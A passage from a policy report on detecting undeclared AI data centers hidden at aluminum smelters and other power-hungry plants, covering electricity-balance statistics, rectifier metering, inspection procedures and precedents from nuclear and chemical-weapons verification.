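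Many of these sites are hard to spot in national capacity lists because the lists still include idle smelters. Plautz reports that the US Geological Survey counted six American smelters, only two of which ran at full capacity in 2025. The six included Hawesville and New Madrid, which were producing nothing. A checker who estimated power demand from the capacity of all six, at a normal rate of consumption, would have allowed hundreds of megawatts for plants that no longer needed them. New Madrid probably deserves the closest watch of the idle American plants because it would be quick to reuse. It ran until January 2024, and Bell says it is widely seen as technically able to restart.

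Mozal, in Mozambique, is a much larger example. The smelter was still on care and maintenance (idle, but kept in good enough condition to sell or restart) in July 2026, when its owner, South32, left it out of a sale of most of its aluminum business to Alcoa (de Bruyn, *South32 to sell most of its aluminium assets to Alcoa Corporation*, 2026). Mozal could make about 580,000 tonnes a year, which takes more than 900 megawatts. Nothing suggests that anyone is using that connection for computing. Mozal's power came through lines from South Africa, so companies in more than one country should have records of how far the load fell.

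Some of the biggest gaps may be in China. In 2019 the producer China Hongqiao planned to move about 2 million tonnes of annual capacity from Shandong to Yunnan, where hydropower was plentiful. Producing that much aluminum takes about 3,200 megawatts, and in Shandong much of that power came from the company's own coal-fired stations. Transfers of production quota show which plants were due to close. The checker should then find out what happened to their power stations, because a captive station that burns as much coal after its potlines close as it did before must be supplying another user.

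The name "former smelter" is a poor guide to which closed sites to inspect. Alcoa's ten American sites for sale include an area for storing refinery waste and a plant that made aluminum fluoride, neither of which used power on the scale of a smelter. Alcoa finished demolishing the Badin smelter in North Carolina in 2012. Intalco, in Washington State, stopped producing in 2020 but belongs much higher on the list because it is still connected to the grid and would have needed about 450 megawatts at full capacity.

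Old smelters that now hold bitcoin mines need repeat visits, because the declaration can become outdated without any new construction. Greenidge Generation, another mine in New York, has renamed itself Vulcan and wants to become a data center. It has asked the grid operator for 200 more megawatts. When Misdary asked the state's environmental agency in July 2026, the agency had received no application for a change of use. The power request was public, so a checker who followed the grid operator's records would have seen it before any such application was filed.

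## Measuring computing beside a plant that really works

A smelter with warm potrooms, alumina arriving and metal leaving is real, but it may still share its power with undeclared computers. A checker can test for this by calculating the unexplained power:

unexplained power = measured supply − (verified output × specific electricity consumption)

Specific electricity consumption is the electricity used per tonne of product. Multiplying it, in megawatt-hours per tonne, by output in tonnes per hour gives power in megawatts.

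A smelter that makes 626,000 tonnes of aluminum a year, or 71.4 tonnes an hour, needs 1,000 megawatts if each tonne takes 14 megawatt-hours. If the meter on the incoming lines averages 1,100 megawatts, 100 megawatts are unexplained. But the checker knows neither the output nor the consumption per tonne exactly, so some or all of that gap could be error.

### How the errors combine

Suppose the checker knows each of those two figures with a standard error of 3 percent. This means there is about a two-in-three chance that the true value is within 3 percent of the estimate. If the errors are independent, they sometimes cancel, so the combined error is less than 6 percent:

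√(3² + 3²) = 4.2 percent

For this smelter, that is 42 megawatts. Even a half-percent error in the meter reading would raise the total by less than one megawatt.

The 100-megawatt gap is therefore 2.4 standard errors. A smelter with no hidden computing would show a gap that large by chance about one time in 110. About 200 smelters are large enough to account for a 100-megawatt load. If inspectors tested them all once a year with data of this quality, they should expect to find about two such gaps by chance alone.

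If they investigated only gaps above 100 megawatts, they would also miss a hidden load of exactly 100 megawatts half the time, because the error is as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) describes a formula that nuclear inspectors once used to account for both missed cases and false alarms. The smallest loss they could expect to detect was 3.29 times the standard error, which gives a 95 percent chance of detection and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

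By that standard, the checker would investigate any gap above 70 megawatts and could reliably detect a hidden load of 140 megawatts. A 140-megawatt data center could hold 120,000 to 140,000 H100-equivalents of recent Nvidia hardware, or 48,000 to 56,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei hardware.

An error of 3 percent in the consumption figure is fairly optimistic. The usual range of 13 to 15 megawatt-hours per tonne is a spread of 143 megawatts at this plant. The checker can narrow the range by studying the plant's cells, but should not divide the site's past electricity use by its past output. If the computers were already running, the result would include their power, and the unexplained power would come out close to zero.

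### Metering at the rectifiers

All the electricity for the cells passes through the rectifiers, so meters there measure the potlines' consumption directly, and the checker no longer has to estimate it from the amount of metal produced. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes a similar point about measuring the power of AI chips. The more other equipment shares the meter, the more consumption the checker has to estimate and subtract, and each estimate adds error.

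In the example, about 950 of the smelter's 1,000 megawatts go through the rectifiers, and the other 50 power the fans, pumps and casthouse. Suppose the meters at the rectifiers and on the incoming lines are each accurate to half a percent, and the checker knows the other 50 megawatts to within 20 percent. The three errors are then about 5, 5 and 10 megawatts, which combine to about 12. The table compares this with the first calculation and repeats both for a 300-megawatt smelter.

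| Smelter and data | Standard error (MW) | A 100 MW hidden load, in standard errors | Smallest load reliably detected (MW) | H100-equivalents it could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW, output and consumption each to 3% | 42 | 2.4 | 140 | 120,000–140,000 |
| 1,000 MW, meters at the rectifiers | 12 | 8 | 40 | 34,000–40,000 |
| 300 MW, output and consumption each to 3% | 13 | 8 | 42 | 36,000–42,000 |
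| 300 MW, meters at the rectifiers | 3.6 | 27 | 12 | 10,000–12,000 |

A checker with rectifier meters can test the larger smelter about as well as a checker without them can test the smaller one. The biggest remaining error comes from the fans, pumps and casthouse. If separate meters reduced that error from 20 percent to 5 percent, the smallest detectable load at the 1,000-megawatt smelter would fall to about 24 megawatts. A better meter on the main line would help much less.

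The checker still has to compare the rectifier readings with the weight of metal produced, because the readings measure only the electricity entering the circuit. Dividing the potline's voltage by the number of working cells gives the average cell voltage, which the checker can put into the earlier formula for electricity per tonne. If the weighed metal accounts for much less electricity than the rectifiers supplied, either the production figure is wrong or something besides the cells is on the circuit.

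Briefly cutting power to the potlines would be an even more direct test. A potline can usually go without power for about an hour before its cells are in danger. If the operator switches off one potline at a time, the drop in the site's load shows how much power each was using. Subtracting the potlines' total from the site's normal load gives the load of everything else, which here should be about 50 megawatts. If it is 150, the operator has to explain the other 100, however efficient the smelter is.

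A steelworks with one arc furnace stops melting after every batch. The works described earlier, which makes 1.26 million tonnes a year, should drop to around 15 megawatts while the furnace is empty. If readings taken every minute never fell below 100 megawatts, the checker could infer that something else was drawing at least 85 or so, without knowing how much electricity the steel took.

None of these methods would be enough to enforce the strictest proposals. One of the draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, which 10,000 H100s working at 40 percent of their peak speed could complete in about three days. It would also monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s, which draw less than 20 kilowatts, far too little to detect in a smelter's electricity accounts.

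### Honest reasons for a gap

A real gap can have causes other than computers. The table gives rough examples for the 1,000-megawatt smelter when the checker relies on the incoming meter and the metal. The examples are calculated from assumed values, not measured at particular plants.

| Cause | Example | Apparent gap | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aging cells | Cells run 0.1 volt higher than assumed | 23 MW | Voltage and age of each cell |
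| Restarts | In one month, 100 cells each draw full power for three days before making metal | 21 MW that month | Restart dates and the first metal from each cell |
| Casting and anode plants | They use 0.2 MWh per tonne of aluminum that the checker left out | 14 MW | Separate meters, and any anodes sold |
| Electrical losses | Transformers and rectifiers lose an extra 1.5% of the supply | 15 MW | Equipment test certificates and temperatures |
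| Own power station | The station uses 7% of its output itself, and the checker metered its generators | 75 MW | A meter where the power leaves the station |
| Stock changes | Three days' metal stays in the yard, and the checker counted only shipments | 99 MW over a month, 8 MW over a year | Stock at the start and end |

Several of these causes have a typical pattern over time. A cell's voltage tends to rise as its lining wears out and to fall after workers replace the lining. If old cells cause the gap, as an operator may claim, the gap should be smaller in a potline with newer linings. A smelter that started all its cells at about the same time may legitimately use a little more electricity each year until relining begins. A gap caused by a restart should shrink within weeks. If it remains after the last cell has settled, the restart was not the main cause.

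Electrical losses turn into heat, so an operator who claimed 100 megawatts of extra losses would have to explain how transformers and rectifiers designed for far smaller losses were still working.

The power station needs the most care because mistakes there can cause errors in either direction. Metering the generators instead of the line to the smelter makes a plant with no hidden load look suspicious. If the checker misses a generator or a cable, the measured supply is too low and a hidden load may not appear in the calculation. The checks that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends for data centers also make sense at a smelter. Inspectors would look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and compare the meter reading with the cooling, the electrical equipment and the heat given off.

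Purchased metal can also conceal a gap, because many casthouses melt scrap or ingots along with metal from the potlines. If the checker counts 10,000 tonnes of purchased metal a year as the smelter's own production, the calculation will attribute 16 megawatts to the cells that they never used. The checker should therefore calculate production as shipments plus any increase in stock, minus purchased metal, and confirm that the result matches the alumina the plant used.

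Each explanation needs its own evidence. The examples in the table, excluding restarts and stock changes, add up to 127 megawatts, so a checker who accepted them all on the operator's word could explain away the entire 100-megawatt gap.

### A month of data or a year

The IAEA distinguishes random errors, which average out over repeated measurements, from systematic errors, which stay the same. A longer record therefore reduces only the random errors. The error in weighing the metal may differ slightly each month, but a wrong assumption about the cells' efficiency affects every month in the same way.

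Suppose the 3 percent error in output is random from month to month, while the 3 percent error in consumption stays the same all year. Averaging twelve months of data cuts the output error to 0.9 percent but doesn't reduce the consumption error. The combined error falls from 42 megawatts to 31, so even a full year of data would be only just enough to detect a 100-megawatt load reliably. Measuring cell voltages for a few days might help more.

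The systematic error matters much less when the checker compares a smelter with its own past. If 100 megawatts of computers start up halfway through the year, the unexplained power rises by 100 megawatts while the error in the assumed efficiency stays the same. The difference between the two six-month averages has a standard error of about 17 megawatts, so the rise is nearly six standard errors. But computers that were running from the first month would cause no rise, so inspectors must first confirm by other means that the site has no undeclared data center during a starting period.

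Monthly tests give earlier warning than annual ones but produce more false alarms. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, testing 200 honest smelters every month would produce about 120 false alarms a year. A 1 percent rate would produce a more manageable 24, but the smallest load that inspectors could reliably detect would rise by about a fifth. Monthly figures seem best for noticing changes, and annual figures seem best for judging the size of a steady gap because stock changes matter much less over a year.

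CNIC's *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)* warns that plutonium discrepancies too small to matter in any one year might add up over several years to more than the amount needed for a bomb. At a smelter, a gap of 60 megawatts would likewise be below the alarm level every year. If it stayed the same size from year to year, either the consumption figure would be wrong or something else would be using the power, and the checker should find out which.

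### Missing plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem for decades. At a plant that handles plutonium or uranium, they take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with the closing stock. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for". It should be zero if the plant handles only sealed items that inspectors can count, but some difference is normal if the plant processes powders or liquids, because these must be measured and no measurement is perfect.

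The inspectors divide the difference by its standard error, much as a checker would at a smelter. They usually treat a difference of more than two or three standard errors as significant, depending on how many false alarms they will accept. The expected error in such a balance is 0.2 percent of the material at a uranium enrichment plant and 1 percent of the plutonium at a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. The smelter's 4.2 percent error is much larger than either, but rectifier meters reduce it to about 1.2 percent.

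Even a 1 percent measurement error can be too large at a big plant. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. Lyman describes a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT for the reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, Japan, designed to handle 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. With a 1 percent error and one stock count a year, 246 kilograms, more than 30 times the IAEA's target, would have to go missing before inspectors could be confident of a loss.

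The older reprocessing plant at Tokai, also in Japan, shows how hard such a gap can be to explain afterward. In January 2003 the government said the plant had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected since 1977, or nearly 3 percent of the total. In April it reduced the figure to 59 kilograms and blamed a computational error, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). Officials attributed 106 kilograms of the original gap to liquid waste, 12 to pieces of fuel cladding and 29 to radioactive decay. Lyman doubts they could have known these amounts so precisely. The explanation may well be right, but it depended on uncertain measurements of waste.

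Inspectors had a similar dispute at a nearby fuel factory, where about 69 kilograms of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994. The operator believed that it was stuck inside the equipment. Instruments could measure the deposits only to within about 15 percent, or 10 kilograms, so inspectors could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb, and more statistical analysis of the same measurements would not have settled the question. The operator eventually shut the plant down, cleaned out or replaced equipment at a cost of $100 million, and reduced the unaccounted-for amount to less than 10 kilograms.

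Electricity is easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because it doesn't collect in pipes or waste tanks. Miller calculated that weekly balances could detect an abrupt loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, but a full count at a large plutonium plant takes about a week. A smelter's meters can be read every hour while it runs. But frequent readings are useful only if someone acts on them. At the British reprocessing plant Thorp, a leak of solution containing 190 kilograms of plutonium went unnoticed for eight months, although the operator had described its near-real-time accounting as fully operational. The first warning came from the accounts, but not until March 2005.

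The IAEA also distinguishes two ways of hiding a loss. A cheater can keep accurate records and rely on measurement error to hide the missing material, or can falsify the records. Statistical tests on the balance may catch a loss hidden by measurement error, but inspectors need their own measurements to catch falsified records. At a smelter, they would need to weigh some of the metal and check the meters themselves, as well as examine the operator's figures.

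When a result is unclear, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests first asking for clarification, then investigating the site more closely. A gap of 2.4 standard errors is enough to justify both steps, but not to accuse a government of cheating.

### What the smelter costs and what the computers cost

The computers in a data center that uses a tenth of a smelter's power could cost as much as the smelter, which makes it more plausible that a state would run an entire smelter to hide them. Emirates Global Aluminium expected to spend about $4 billion on a smelter at Inola, Oklahoma, that would make 600,000 tonnes a year, according to *Century to take 40% of project to build first US aluminum smelter*. At 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, it would need about 960 megawatts, close to the smelter in the example here. The partners have since raised the planned capacity to 750,000 tonnes, but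 Scheyder (2026), in *What's next for Trump's aluminum smelter project in Oklahoma?*, still gives the cost as $4 billion, which may be too low for the larger plant. Century had earlier planned a $5 billion smelter of its own, according to Canary Media's *It takes two aluminum firms to build one power-hungry smelter, apparently*.

Estimates for data centers vary more. Epoch AI puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of computer power, including $30 billion for the computing hardware. A site that draws 100 megawatts, including cooling, would therefore cost $3.1 to $3.7 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion per gigawatt from the research firm Bernstein and $50 to $60 billion from Nvidia. Foxconn, which builds AI servers, estimates $47 billion per gigawatt for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems, according to Digital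 Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. By these estimates, 100 megawatts would cost about $3 billion to $6 billion.

Building a new smelter just to hide that data center would therefore roughly double the cost. It would also take years and attract attention. Emirates Global Aluminium announced its Oklahoma plans in May 2025, and by September 2026 the project still faced strong local opposition. The town had imposed a moratorium on smelter permits that June. A government with more control over its towns could move faster, and it would also get a useful supply of aluminum. So the cost makes this kind of deception less likely but doesn't rule it out.

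An existing smelter, by contrast, is already paid for and earns money from its metal. If it lost $200 on every tonne, it would lose about $125 million a year. A 100-megawatt data center would be worth much more. Its buildings would rent for $170 to $200 million a year at the rate in Anthropic's Hawesville lease, and its hardware would add $430 to $500 million a year, based on Epoch AI's cost spread over five years. The smelter would have to lose around $1,000 a tonne to match that total.

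If the smelter gave up a tenth of its production to free the power, it would make about 63,000 fewer tonnes a year. That metal would be worth about $190 million at $3,000 a tonne, though the smelter would save some of this on alumina and anodes. A profitable smelter deserves the same electricity checks as an unprofitable one, because its owner could host the computers without losing money on the metal.

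## What inspectors can settle on the ground

An electricity balance can show that a plant uses more power than its output explains, but not where the extra power goes. Inspectors can find out by following the cables. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, a data center should be obvious from the inside because of its racks and cooling equipment. Finding the right room is harder, because a data center that drew a tenth of a 500-megawatt smelter's power would need only 300 to 400 modern racks, which could fit in a large workshop.

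### The order of a visit

The table describes a visit to the example 500-megawatt smelter by a team of about six. The times are rough estimates because there seems to be no public record of such an inspection.

| Step | Question it answers | Time | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the power from the incoming lines to every large load | Where does the electricity go? | 1 day | Cables that branch off before the substation, and generators elsewhere on the site |
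| Watch the cells run | Is the plant making metal, and how much power does that take? | Half a day to a day | Whether it runs this way all year |
| Sample the metal | Did these ingots come from these cells? | An hour on site, then days in a laboratory | Smelters with the same suppliers make similar metal |
| Trace the cooling | Is anything else giving off heat? | 1 day | Equipment that is switched off during the visit |
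| Compare sales, customs and purchase records | Did the plant make this much all year? | Several weeks | Records from companies that the same government controls |

A plant with no live cells fails on the first morning. A mixed site takes the whole visit.

Inspectors start at the substation by comparing the operator's wiring diagram with the equipment and listing every transformer and large feeder (a circuit that carries power onward). Most of the power should go to the rectifiers, and the inspectors have to trace every other feeder to whatever it supplies. A 50-megawatt data center on a 33-kilovolt feeder draws about 875 amperes, which needs heavy cables and switchgear that the operator would have to explain. Portable meters clipped to the substation's measuring circuits show the current in each feeder. The total power in the feeders should match the supply, less small losses, and any feeder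 the operator calls a spare should carry nothing.

In the potrooms, the inspectors count the live cells and measure the voltage across each one. At a minute per cell, measuring all 227 takes nearly four hours. The voltages should add up to about 950 volts, which at 500,000 amperes comes to 477 megawatts. The inspectors should also pick a few cells at random and watch the crew take the bath's temperature and siphon off metal.

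Inspectors can measure production without the operator's records by adding a little copper to a cell and tracking its concentration as new aluminum dilutes it. If a cell holds 20 tonnes of metal and makes 3.8 tonnes a day, the concentration should fall by about a sixth each day. The measurement takes several days, so it suits a follow-up visit better than a first one.

At a hydrogen plant, inspectors would read the voltage and current of every stack and compare them with the flow in the pipeline. At a steelworks, they would watch three batches, which takes about two and a half hours, and check that the load falls whenever the furnace is empty.

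Product samples mainly help inspectors detect goods made elsewhere. Aluminum fresh from a cell contains traces of gallium from the alumina, and of nickel and vanadium from the coke in the anodes. If the ingots in the yard have a very different pattern of trace elements, the plant may have bought them. Traces of methane or carbon monoxide in supposedly electrolytic hydrogen would suggest that it came from natural gas.

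If inspectors have missed a cable, they can still find the computers by tracing the cooling. Removing 50 megawatts of heat with water that warms by 10°C takes about 1.2 cubic meters of water a second, enough to fill a pipe about 80 centimeters across. Inspectors can measure the flow with an ultrasonic meter strapped to the outside of a pipe, then calculate the heat from the flow and the water temperatures on either side of the equipment. At the example smelter, the casthouse and rectifiers account for about 20 megawatts. If a large cooling unit serves neither, its pipes should lead to something the team hasn't yet seen.

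Checking the records takes longest because the inspectors have to ask other companies. If the smelter gave a tenth of its power to computers but still claimed full production, about a tenth of its reported metal would not exist. Inspectors can check by tracing a random sample of its more than 10,000 yearly truckloads to their buyers. If one load in ten were invented, a sample of 29 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. This works only if the buyers answer honestly, so foreign customers and customs offices are the best to ask.

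### What the AI proposals say about inspections

Most proposals for AI agreements include inspections, but few cover factories in detail. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a place where one country suspects another of cheating. But they list both as ways to keep known facilities within the rules, not as ways to find hidden ones.

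Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspections could start immediately, while many technical methods need years of development. They propose that inspectors count the chips in data centers and install cameras to check that none are removed. Wasil and colleagues propose checking chip serial numbers and activity logs, and also suggest challenge inspections. These plans are sensible for a declared data center, but a smelter has no declared stock of chips to count, so inspectors there would have to start with the electricity.

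In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues list inspections for hidden clusters among 15 supplementary methods, which they consider too limited or too easy to get around to rely on alone. They note in a footnote that a state might hide a data center in what looks like another kind of facility. They expect this to cost more and involve more accomplices than building one openly, which gives whistleblower programs and interviews a better chance of exposing it. At a smelter, the electricians who maintain the substation would be good people to interview, because they would have to know about any large new feeder.

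The draft treaty is the most specific about industry. It says that investigating unusually high power use might mean sending inspectors to every aluminum smelter to confirm that none has become a secret data center. Its challenge inspections would be a poor way to do this, because it allows only 20 a year in any one country. About 110 Chinese smelters are large enough to explain a 100-megawatt load, so visiting them all would take China's entire quota for five and a half years. Each challenge inspection would also need the consensus of the treaty's executive council, so a government with a seat on the council could presumably block an inspection of its own smelter. Routine visits to smelters would make more sense, with challenge inspections saved for undeclared sites.

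### Powers that inspectors already have

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides for routine and challenge inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). According to the American Chemical Society, the OPCW had made more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries by June 2014 and had visited over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. These visits are cooperative checks that a plant's declaration is correct, and they do not imply that anyone suspects the plant.

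A member that requests a challenge inspection is accusing another member of a violation. It can request one anywhere in that member's territory, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of the council's members vote to do so within 12 hours. This right is much stronger than what the draft AI treaty offers, but the process is slow. The government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. It can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, while the inspectors negotiate over the site's boundary and watch the exits. The inspection can last 84 hours, enough for all the physical steps in the table.

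No country appears to have requested a challenge inspection in nearly 30 years. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention without asking for one. A country that makes a request may have to reveal how it got its information, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. If an AI agreement relied on challenge inspections to check smelters, inspectors might never visit one.

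A better model for smelters is a power the IAEA uses far more often, called *complementary access*. Under an agreement called the Additional Protocol, the agency can request access to places beyond the usual inspection points to check for undeclared nuclear material or activities. It normally gives 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if its inspectors are already at the site. It does this more than a hundred times in a typical year, and nobody has to accuse the country of anything first.

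Both systems allow *managed access*, which lets the host protect secrets unrelated to the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, staff can put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers and, in some cases, limit inspectors to rooms they choose at random. At a smelter, the operator could cover the screens that control the cells. But random selection would be a bad compromise, because if one building in 20 held computers and the inspectors could enter five, they would miss it three times out of four. They should insist on following every large feeder to its end, even if they see nothing else in the building.

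### Al Hakam and Kalaye Electric

Iraq built Al Hakam, southwest of Baghdad, to produce anthrax and botulinum toxin. After the 1991 Gulf War, it told the UN Special Commission, which was overseeing its disarmament, that the plant made protein for animal feed. Inspectors first visited in 1991, and Iraq maintained this claim for almost four more years. The same fermenters could make weapons agents or feed, and the plant did produce some feed after the war.

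Purchase records did much more to expose Al Hakam than the plant's appearance did. In 1988, Iraq imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture that bacteria grow in. It said the medium was for hospital laboratories, but those laboratories used less than 200 kilograms a year, and about 17 tonnes were missing. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, and the commission had the plant demolished the following year.

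A mixed site resembles Al Hakam because its declared product is real, so seeing metal leave the cells would not clear a smelter, just as seeing feed did not clear Al Hakam. But while a fermenter can switch from feed to anthrax, an aluminum cell can't do computing. The computers need their own room, power supply and cooling, so inspectors at a smelter have something separate to find. The Iraqi enrichment plant at Tarmiya supposedly made transformers, but the building lacked the machines to make them.

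Iran tested centrifuges for enriching uranium in a workshop at Kalaye Electric in Tehran, supposedly a watch factory. It let IAEA inspectors see part of the site in March 2003 and the rest in May, but did not let them take samples until August. By then workers had substantially renovated the building. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas.

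That delay would be much more damaging in an AI inspection, because computers leave no equivalent of uranium dust. In five months an operator could remove the racks and most of the wiring and pipes. A delay of a few days matters less, because hundreds of racks, each weighing over a tonne, are hard to move past people watching the gates, and switching them off would cause a sudden drop in the site's load. If the team has meter readings from before the request, it should ask about any such drop when it arrives.

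### Al-Shifa and the cost of a false alarm

On August 20, 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed Al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, and killed a night watchman. The US government said the plant was connected to Osama bin Laden and the production of VX nerve agent. Its main physical evidence was a soil sample, collected near the factory, that reportedly contained a chemical used to make VX. Later tests commissioned by the factory's owner found no trace of the chemical. In 1999 the United States released the owner's frozen assets, but it never formally withdrew the accusation.

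Al-Shifa had made a large share of Sudan's medicines. Sudan asked for a UN investigation, which the United States opposed. A challenge inspection was impossible because Sudan did not join the Chemical Weapons Convention until the following year.

Syria, however, was already a member in April 2018, when the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites there after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for an inspection instead. It also questions the choice of one target, the Barzah research center, which OPCW inspectors had visited twice in 2017 and where they had reported no violations.

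The draft AI treaty would allow military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort, so wrongly concluding that a smelter hides a data center could be just as serious. One unexplained gap in a smelter's electricity accounts would be as weak a basis for an attack as a single soil sample. Even a strike on the substation alone could freeze the cells and shut the plant down for months.

### Objections to letting inspectors in

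Governments have often refused inspections on grounds of sovereignty. As *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts, Soviet objections held up arms control during the Cold War, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence. Later treaties allowed inspections. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors weigh and scan vehicles leaving former missile factories without entering the factories. Even an accepted right of inspection can lapse, however. New START, a later nuclear treaty, allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each a year, but the visits stopped in 2020 and had not resumed when the treaty's term ended in February 2026.

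Secrecy is a more practical objection. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls the tradeoff between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could let states and companies prove compliance without exposing their secrets. A smelter needs simpler safeguards than a data center, because inspectors have no reason to look at software or models. Its electricity use per tonne is commercially sensitive because it reveals much of the plant's costs. The inspectorate could keep those figures confidential and tell other governments only whether the balance was within the agreed error.

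A government can also refuse access. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation. That rule would be harsh for a military base, which may have other secrets to protect, but more reasonable for a commercial smelter, especially if the operator has already agreed to managed access. The draft treaty would require access within 24 hours and let officials inspect people and vehicles leaving in the meantime.

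### Permanent meters and advance declarations

Permanent meters would reduce the number of visits and the damage from delay. Inspectors would install them on the incoming lines, the rectifiers, the output of any on-site power station and every other large feeder. Each meter would sit in a sealed case and send encrypted readings about every minute. If a typical smelter needed 20 meters, the roughly 200 smelters large enough to account for a 100-megawatt load would need about 4,000. That is well within what the IAEA manages, which includes more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, according to a passage quoted in the draft treaty.

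A meter records only the power that passes through it, so inspectors would still need to return at unpredictable times to check the seals and look for new cables. If a meter fails, the operator should have to report it within hours and accept a visit. Otherwise, the operator could use a fault to hide a month of computing.

An agreement could also require governments to declare every site above a certain load before it connects to the grid. The declaration would give the site's coordinates, owner, purpose, meter numbers, wiring diagram and expected power use. Any later feeder above an agreed size would need a new declaration. An undeclared 50-megawatt feeder would then be a violation whether or not inspectors could prove what it powered, much as an undeclared chemical weapons plant violates the Chemical Weapons Convention even if it is empty.

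The inspection workload would be manageable at first. The OPCW averaged about 320 inspections a year up to 2014, so a similar organization could visit all 200 smelters annually and still have time for steelworks and electrolysis plants. But the threshold would have to fall as chips improved. At 10 megawatts, the list would include many ordinary factories, and inspectors could visit most of them only once every several years.
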